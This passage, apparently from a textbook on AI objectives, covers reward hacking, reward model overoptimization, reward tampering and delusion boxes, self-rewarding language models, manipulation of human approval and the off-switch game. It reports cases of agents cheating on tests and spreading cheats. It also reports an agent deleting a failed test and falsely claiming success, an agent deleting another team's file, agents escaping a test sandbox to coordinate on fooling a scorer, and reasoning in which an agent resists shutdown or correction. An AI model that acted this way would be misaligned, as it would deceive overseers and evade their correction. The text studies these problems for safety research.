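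Pan and colleagues also found that the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a designer who checked that they agreed on ordinary driving would have had little warning. A sudden change is also hard to predict from smaller agents, so the researchers proposed training detectors to compare a new agent's behavior with that of a trusted one.

### The rise and fall of quality under a reward model

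Reward models learned from people's judgments also have faults, though unintended ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimized against such a reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, optimized language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

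They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. In both, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL, the measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point, these curves fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

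reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α represents the initial benefit of optimizing, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 the results are:

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
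| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), which here is 2 and corresponds to choosing among roughly 150 answers. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so the curve beyond 1,000 was a prediction.

Random error alone would not usually produce this fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around 0 with the same spread. Then an answer that scores 2 on the proxy has a true score of 1 on average, and one that scores 4 has a true score of 2, so the average true score still rises with the proxy score. A falling curve suggests that hard optimization finds answers that the proxy overrates for some systematic reason.

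Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and beyond that they improved steadily with more data. Larger proxies were also more robust. The KL penalty acted only like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score available at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and its findings on capability are hard to reconcile with those of Pan and colleagues. The larger model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more, as its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This is evidence against the idea that a bigger model always exploits a given fault more. However, a fivefold difference in size is much smaller than the differences in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments,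 so a threshold could lie beyond it.

Some newer methods adjust a language model directly from comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using another language model's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for answer length, which such training easily exaggerates, did not remove the fall in quality.

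*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a formula that includes the amount of training data. With M comparisons and a limit K on how far the model may move, performance grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

Ignoring constants, log M is about 13.8 for a million comparisons, and letting the model move further than that brings no more improvement. A billion comparisons raise log M to 20.7 but raise the maximum improvement by only about 22%. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the judgments. A learned standard can therefore keep getting better, but each improvement needs far more data than the last.

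### When correct work fails the test

Errors in a standard can also penalize good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real software projects, which developers screened for fairness along with their tests. For some time it was a leading measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*).

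This case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write standards in advance, because programs are unusually easy to check and experts had already looked for such faults. False rejections also give an agent in training more reason to cheat. If the tests accept 80% of correct solutions, an agent that solves the problems correctly gets an average reward of 0.8, while one that uses a trick that always passes the tests gets 1.

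Agents have found other ways around the same benchmark. NIST, the US standards agency, uses it to illustrate "solution contamination," in which an agent passes a test using information it was not supposed to have, for example by looking up the answer instead of working it out.

### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched a public set of safety tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the company ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file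 storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
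| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The uncertainty makes close rankings unreliable, but it cannot account for the gap between the top and bottom of the table. For Claude Opus 5.5, it ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Other tests give different rates. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tasks, where agents search simulated systems for hidden strings of text, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it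 had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

Counting how often agents cheat is difficult because evaluators usually rely on people or language models to spot it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in computing tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives reliable counts, but only for the planted loopholes.

An agent's behavior can also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Agents that rarely cheated on their own cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's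 cheat accepted.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected, and nearly all copied one marked as accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

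These results make a low cheating rate per agent less reassuring for large teams. If 100 agents each cheat independently in 0.8% of runs, there is a 55% chance that at least one cheats, and the others may then see how it was done. The textbook's critic corrects one agent at a time, but in Vaid's experiments a correct verdict on one agent's work was not enough to stop other agents from imitating it.

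It is less clear how strongly cheating spreads outside experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated system where they were taking a cybersecurity test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the scorer. The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find such a board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may only have encouraged agents that were already trying to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter controlled what each agent saw.

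### Improving and repairing the standard

Defenders of fixed standards can point out that some of the most capable models available have very low cheating rates in Gray Swan's results. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. This counts against a simple reading of Pan and colleagues, on which greater capability always means more exploitation. Developers have evidently learned to train agents that usually do the task as intended even where a shortcut exists. NIST still expects that more capable models may also get better at finding new ways to cheat, and a test can miss methods that nobody has recognized as cheating.

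Designers can also correct a standard between rounds of training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when this works. The designer rewards the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use, and changes the reward before other attributes offer more. On the recommendation site, that means rewarding revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stopping. The method guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective. If the agent can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

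*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers another guarantee. Under its assumptions, an agent that fully optimizes the repaired reward does at least as well, measured by the true reward, as a chosen reference agent. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. The guarantee is modest, since the reference agent may not be very good, but it would have ruled out the outcome in the final row of the recommendation example if the starting site had been the reference.

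Another option is to optimize less, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for doing so. In the gold-model experiments, stopping when the gold score peaked would have avoided the later decline. But a designer needs some measure of quality other than the proxy to know when to stop.

The defenders' strongest examples come from domains with exact checks, such as mathematical proofs written in Lean. Even there, the program that applies the rule must be free of loopholes. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study from September 2026 in which 100 agents worked on proofs and shared their discoveries. They solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the swarm cleared the remaining 34 with fake proofs in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints,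 but they had no way to stop the cheating. The fault was in the grader, which engineers can fix without changing the definition of a valid proof.

### What would settle the question

A persuasive test would follow several generations of agents on new, private tasks and compare their scores with careful judgments of the same work that were not used in training. If the gap between score and judgment kept shrinking as the agents became more capable, including for loopholes that nobody had planted or warned about, there would be a good case that a good enough standard can be given in advance. If the gap shrank only for familiar loopholes, the test would show only that designers can fix the problems they already know about.

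In formal mathematics, the evidence is already good enough. If the theorem is stated correctly and the checker is sound, people can rely on a proof however the agent found it. Ordinary programming is an intermediate case. The SWE-bench Verified audit shows that expert tests can be badly wrong. But developers can inspect the code, add tests and undo most mistakes, so an imperfect standard is often good enough to start with.

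The test is much harder to run for something like a recommendation system, because it requires a trustworthy measure of what the standard omits. A designer who could measure community well-being cheaply and accurately would have put it in the reward. Slow and expensive measurements can still help. A site could survey a few thousand users twice a year. That is far too little data to train on, but it might be enough to show that well-being is falling while revenue rises.

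## What happens when an agent can influence its own standard?

The agent in the boat race circled to collect power-ups but never changed how the game awarded points. An agent that can change the scoring has an easier way to score well, so Russell and Norvig put the standard where the agent can't change it.

The taxi that learned from tips shows what goes wrong without that rule. It ended with a value of 3.5 for smooth driving and 0.875 for violent driving. Suppose it can now edit its reward function and sets the reward for every trip to 10, the highest number the program accepts. Each value again moves halfway toward the reward. After three more trips in each style, the values are 9.19 and 8.86. The gap has shrunk from 2.63 to 0.33 and will keep halving. The taxi can no longer improve, because every trip earns the same reward, and it is losing what it had learned about driving smoothly.

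A taxi that learns only by trial and error may never discover this edit, but one that can predict the results of its actions could plan it.

### Agents that control what they observe

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered what ideal agents would do with a "delusion box," a device that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. In the taxi, such a device could sit between the tip sensor and the computer and report a large tip after every trip. The reward function would stay the same but receive false information.

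Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and arrive as part of the agent's observations. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having a delusion box, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if it has one. Using the box is worth at least p, because the box can always report a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most

p × r + (1 − p) × 1

which generously assumes that honest work earns the maximum if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 and 91% if it earns 0.9. Making honest work more rewarding delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, unless honest work already earns the maximum.

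Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would fake the observations that satisfy the goal if that were quicker than achieving it. An agent that tries to predict its observations would replace them with something easy to predict. Accuracy is therefore an unsafe standard for an agent that can choose what it sees, though a forecaster that takes no actions can't manipulate its observations this way. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because watching a signal it had programmed itself would teach it little about the world.

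They then let the environment change the agent's program too. A reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box can get the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. In the special case they analyze, the best such agent therefore behaves exactly like one whose only purpose is to survive. These arguments concern ideal agents that no computer could run, so they show which behavior maximizing an observed reward would favor, but not how likely a real system is to discover that behavior.

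### A diagram of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the parts of the reward process that an agent might corrupt. The agent might change the reward function itself. For example, a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. If people train or update the reward function, the agent might corrupt their feedback, which Everitt and colleagues treat as another way of tampering with the function. The agent might also corrupt the function's input. A self-driving car, for instance, might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving.

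Their main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, so each diamond should give a reward of 1 and each rock a reward of −1. The reward function starts with these two values swapped. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects them. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the values between −1 and 1.

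Everitt and colleagues draw such situations as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. Let S₁ and S₂ be the positions of everything on the grid at two successive moments, A₁ the agent's first action, Θ₁ and Θ₂ the reward functions in force at those moments, Θ* the reward function the designer intends, and R₂ the reward the agent receives at the second moment. The relevant arrows are these:

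- S₁ → A₁: the agent sees the grid before it acts.
- S₁ → S₂ and A₁ → S₂: the new positions depend on the old ones and on what the agent does.
- S₂ → R₂ and Θ₂ → R₂: the reward depends on the new positions and on the reward function then in force.
- Θ₁ → Θ₂, Θ* → Θ₂ and S₁ → Θ₂: the reward function carries over from the previous moment, unless the user corrects it or something on the grid changes it.
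- A₁ → Θ₂: the agent can change the reward function, either directly or by avoiding the user.

The agent's action can affect its reward in two ways. The designer wants the agent to use A₁ → S₂ → R₂, by moving diamonds. The agent can also use A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, by changing the reward for each type of object. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to set the rewards for diamonds and rocks to 1 each and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would receive a reward of 3, while the intended reward would be 1 − 2 = −1.

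If a diagram contains no route through the reward function, the agent has no reason to tamper with it. Even when there is a route, the agent may not have a reason. For example, it would gain nothing by changing a function that already gave every situation the maximum reward. Designers could try to remove the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ with encryption or isolation, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that these defenses would hold indefinitely against increasingly capable agents.

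### Judging plans by the current reward function

Their alternative leaves the arrow in place and changes what the agent maximizes. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it will actually receive, each calculated by the reward function in force at the time:

R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves, has the agent judge every future situation by the function it has now:

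R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

Suppose the taxi's current reward function gives 4 for a smooth trip and 1 for a violent one, and the taxi considers a plan to raise every reward to 10 and then drive violently. An ordinary agent would value this plan at 10 per trip. If the taxi instead judges the plan by its current function, the plan is worth only 1 per trip, so the taxi has no reason to prefer it to smooth driving.

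This remedy can give the agent a reason to resist its designer. Suppose the designer will change the taxi's function at the garage tonight so that only speed counts. The taxi predicts that if it goes to the garage, it will drive violently tomorrow. Its current function gives those trips 1 instead of 4, so it should stay away. In the grid example, an agent that reasons this way avoids the user and collects rocks, which preserves a mistaken standard. LeCun's unchangeable cost would also preserve a mistake, but the agent wouldn't have to do anything to preserve it.

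Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that removes this reason. The agent plans as if it would keep following its present reward function, even though later changes to the function will change what it does. The taxi then expects smooth trips worth 4 tomorrow whether or not it visits the garage, so it has no reason to avoid the visit. In the grid example, this agent leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from an accident or an intruder, so this variant isn't enough for a designer who wants an agent to accept authorized changes and resist all others.

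The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can read the reward function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Judging plans by the current reward function also does not stop an agent from corrupting the function's input. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows, and the agent can add fake diamonds to the picture. The current function would give the fake picture a high score.

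One answer, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. An agent that knows it has stuck a picture of diamonds over its camera doesn't believe there are more diamonds, so it gets no extra reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which could be difficult if they are thousands of numbers inside a neural network.

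### Language models that mark their own work

Researchers have observed some language models tampering with their rewards. Experiments in which a model supplies its own standard by design show more clearly what happens to learning over time. In an early example from 2024, Yuan and colleagues had a model judge its own responses. Much of the later work uses problems with definite answers, so researchers can compare the model's judgments with the correct answers.

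A common method is majority voting. The model answers a problem many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose five of eight attempts give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The five answers of 12 each earn 1, even if the correct answer is 15. The rule never changes, but the model's own behavior determines which answer earns the reward.

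Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models this way on the questions of each test, without showing them the answers. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a broader set of problems:

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
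| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 24.0 | 55.8 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 | 0 | 40.8 | 51.0 |

These are large gains for models that were never told which answers were correct, but such gains did not always last when models trained for longer on more problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the model scored about twice as high as before training. On two of the collections, it matched a model trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO (17,398 problems), it improved for 400 to 600 training steps and then got worse, while the model trained with the correct answers kept improving.

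The model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped just as its accuracy collapsed. Its responses had become essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this perfectly solves the task the model was given, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority of its own answers.

Other methods reward confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) scores each of the model's next-word predictions by how far it is from giving every word the same probability. With only two possible words, a 50–50 prediction scores 0, a 90–10 prediction about 0.51, and a 99–1 prediction about 1.61. The score is the same whether or not the favored word leads to a correct answer.

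### Does the collapse always happen?

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) largely confirms the pattern. It compares five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. The researchers adjusted the training settings for each method, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

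They explain this as sharpening, in which training strengthens the model's existing preferences. If each round of training reached the best policy allowed by a KL penalty of strength β, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer the model gives 40% of the time would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right in only three cases.

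A similar rise and fall occurs in programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one confidence reward raised a small model's score on a programming benchmark to 16.6% by step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that a model trained with real tests reached at step 100. Scores then stalled or declined under all four confidence rewards, and one had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. The models had also learned that short responses earned higher confidence scores, and their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens (word fragments) to roughly 1,000 or fewer. Responses from the model trained with tests stayed at about 5,300 tokens.

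The model's earlier training also affects the result. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority voting produced lasting gains only in models specialized in mathematics. But a Llama model that had not benefited from majority voting did improve with it after first being trained on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting they tried.

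Whether training collapses also depends on the number of problems. He et al. found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently ended in collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to the problems sharing the model's parameters. A change that affects only one problem gets a small share of the training signal, whereas every problem reinforces a general bias toward one answer. In Ding's simplified model, λ measures how strongly the shared bias affects each answer. If the model initially prefers one of two answers and gives it 62% of the time, collapse begins at roughly 5/λ² problems, or about 500 for λ = 0.1 and 130 for λ = 0.2. In a small neural network, removing the shared bias prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

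The strongest evidence for self-marking comes from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), which compares the directions in which majority votes and correct answers push a model's parameters. Averaged over many problems, the two directions were practically the same, because the errors in the votes differed from problem to problem and canceled out. Flipping 20% of the correct labels at random did not change the direction either, but flipping 20% by a common rule based on response length changed it drastically. Its similarity to the original direction was only 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

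The two sets of results are compatible. Wilson and colleagues studied about the first 20 steps of training, and the collapses usually came much later, after the model had developed shared errors that don't cancel out. Even in those 20 steps, training on correct answers worked better than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority votes raised it to 77.2%.

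### Taking the standard out of the model's hands

One remedy that Shafayat and colleagues tested comes close to an experiment on the textbook's rule, and the result supports the rule. They had the original model vote on every problem before training began, then kept those answers fixed. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as one whose votes were updated continuously. The fixed answers still came from a model and were often wrong, but the model in training could no longer change them.

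Fixing the answers may also have drawbacks. Wilson and colleagues found that a frozen model's votes were almost as accurate as the current model's but provided much less of the training signal that correct answers would have provided. Fixed votes also repeat the same mistakes throughout training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a model generally cannot detect a bias in its majority answers without outside information.

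Shafayat and colleagues found that an outside check using correct answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems was enough for them to stop training close to the model's peak performance. *Co-rewarding* (2025) makes agreement harder to fake by also using the model's answers to rephrased versions of each question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply.

A model can also check its own work if the check depends on something it cannot influence, such as arithmetic. He and colleagues used a number puzzle in which the player must, for example, make 24 from 3, 5 and 9. Finding 3 × 5 + 9 takes some searching, but checking it is easy. A small model trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and reached over 80% by judging its own solutions. In the version without that training, the model's judgments became less accurate around step 200, as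 it learned to exploit its own checking, but then recovered.

### Changing what people approve of

When people judge an agent's performance, the agent may be able to influence them. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already affect users' emotions in ways that produce more "likes." If that is true, and the algorithms' purpose is to show people useful content, this is reward tampering.

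A hypothetical writing assistant receives a score of 1 whenever a user approves of its response. At first, users approve of honest criticism 70% of the time and of praise 60% of the time. After months of praise, they have come to expect it, and they approve of criticism only 40% of the time and of praise 90% of the time. At the start, the assistant should criticize if it maximizes its next score, but praise if it maximizes its total score over several years. Praising loses it an average of 0.1 per response for a few months, but after that it scores 0.2 more per response than if it had criticized all along.

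Retraining the reward model on recent judgments, the usual way to repair a learned standard, would not help here. Users now prefer praise, so the reward model would accurately learn their changed taste. Keeping the old reward model would prevent this, but it would also prevent users from correcting its mistakes.

The assistant could also earn approval by hiding an error in a user's essay. This wouldn't change the user's values, but it would distort the information they use to judge the assistant's work. Better tools for checking essays would help with hidden errors, but not with a change in what users want from an assistant.

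### Reported approval and actual preferences

An agent that learns its standard from people can always influence those people. It can still meet the textbook's requirement if, as in an assistance game, its target is what people actually prefer and their approval is only evidence of that. Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning, and their diagram of it has no arrow from the agent's actions to the user's preferences.

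Suppose an automated taxi estimates a 50% chance that a passenger enjoyed a trip. Five-star ratings come from 80% of passengers who enjoyed their trip and 20% of those who didn't. If the taxi offered a voucher in return for five stars, 95% of passengers would give five stars whether or not they enjoyed the trip. A taxi whose goal is to get five stars should offer the voucher, since it raises the chance of getting them from 50% to 95%. But a taxi whose goal is to learn what passengers like should not offer it, because a five-star rating would then leave the estimated chance that the passenger enjoyed the trip at 50% instead of raising it to 80%.

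Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions similar to those for judging plans by the current reward function, such an agent's only reason to influence what people tell it is to make the information more revealing. This could lead it to ask a sensible question, but also to interrogate someone who does not want to be questioned.

As with the horn, the taxi still needs a correct model of how people's reactions relate to their preferences. If its model ignores the effect of vouchers because it treats all feedback as honest, the taxi will take a five-star rating it bought with a voucher as real evidence that the passenger enjoyed the ride.

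Leaving out an arrow from the agent to the standard also assumes that the agent can't change what people want. After months of praise from the writing assistant, users really did prefer it, so the assistant had changed their preferences as well as their reports. An agent that aims to satisfy people's current preferences can therefore change its own target. Fixing the target at their initial preferences prevents this, but the agent will then ignore every later change of mind.

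Everitt and colleagues discuss a target between these two, which is the reward function people would have arrived at if the agent had followed some harmless policy instead. For the assistant, the target might be what users would want after several months with an assistant that only corrected spelling. It would include a user's greater interest in criticism after joining a writing class, since that change would have happened anyway, but not a taste for praise that came from the assistant's own flattery.

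This prevents the agent's actual behavior from influencing the standard, provided the agent can reliably predict what would have happened. The designer must still choose the harmless policy, and the method excludes good influences along with bad ones. If a user learned to value criticism because the assistant's comments had improved their writing, the assistant would have to disregard that preference.

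## Does uncertainty about the objective make an agent accept correction?

A designer who discovers a mistake in a working agent's standard will usually want to stop the agent and correct it. An agent with a fixed reward function may have a reason to prevent this, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it can expect to earn less reward once it is off. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

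Russell and his colleagues argue that an agent that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to accept correction. If its goal is to give people what they want, and it may be wrong about what that is, a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that its plan is bad.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn this argument into a game between a human and a robot. The robot has one plan and doesn't know the plan's value to the human, U. It moves first and has three options:

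- It can act without giving the human a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
- It can defer, which means telling the human its plan and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches it off, for a value of 0.
- It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.

The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, so both players receive the same payoff.

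Suppose a taxi is considering a shortcut over a winding mountain road. With probability 0.6 the passenger is glad to save time, and the shortcut is worth 10. With probability 0.4 the passenger gets carsick, and the shortcut is worth −20. Taking the shortcut without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the taxi defers to a passenger who always decides correctly, the passenger allows the shortcut when it is worth 10 and stops the taxi otherwise, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

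Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always decides correctly is never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The advantage of deferring is the smaller of two amounts:

- the probability that the plan is good × its average value when good
- the probability that the plan is bad × its average cost when bad

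For the taxi these are 6 and 8, so deferring is worth 6 more than the best alternative, switching off. Deferring is still better if the taxi is 95% sure the passenger would like the shortcut, because acting is then worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5.

The result depends on the human's decision being connected to the plan's value. If lightning tripped the switch half the time regardless of the plan's value, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the taxi would do better to switch itself off. A robot that treats people's decisions as random in this way has no reason to keep its switch working.

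The proof also assumes that nothing is lost by waiting, that the robot's beliefs allow for the truth, that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and that the robot receives the human's answer correctly. The proof covers a single decision.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the passenger gives the wrong answer with probability e. The taxi then takes the good shortcut with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and the bad one with probability 0.4 × e, so deferring is worth 6 − 14e. This is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43, so it is still worth consulting a passenger who is wrong four times in ten.

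The limit falls quickly as the taxi learns about the passenger:

| Probability that the passenger would like the shortcut | Value of acting | Value of deferring | The taxi should defer if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

Once the taxi is certain about the objective, it stops deferring if there is any chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove this, and they find it unsurprising because a robot that knows exactly what a person wants can only lose by letting that person make a mistake. They give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger on the way to preschool. Nobody would want that car to offer the child a way to shut it down.

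People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a formula in which the chance that the human allows the plan is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the passenger allows a shortcut worth 10 about 88% of the time and one worth −20 only 2% of the time. This passenger almost never approves a bad plan. But when the taxi is 95% sure that the shortcut is good, deferring is worth 8.35, slightly less than the 8.5 from acting, because the passenger turns down too many good plans. The taxi would then bypass someone who is very good at preventing disasters.

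A confident robot gains little from deferring even to a faultless human. Suppose its belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with an average of 5. Deferring is worth 1.98 more than acting if the standard deviation is 10, 0.42 more if it is 5, and 0.004 more if it is 2. In the last case, the harm from a few seconds' delay might outweigh the benefit of deferring.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but reduced its value to the human, because it could no longer tell which plan to propose. The loss grew with the number of plans the robot could choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

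Later work extends these results beyond bell curves and one formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice, for any beliefs it holds and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfect human, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though the taxi example shows that uncertainty isn't sufficient.

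### The problem of fully updated deference

In every row of the table after the first, the taxi becomes less willing to let the passenger decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bases an objection, called the problem of fully updated deference, on this pattern. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it can predict this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and then act.

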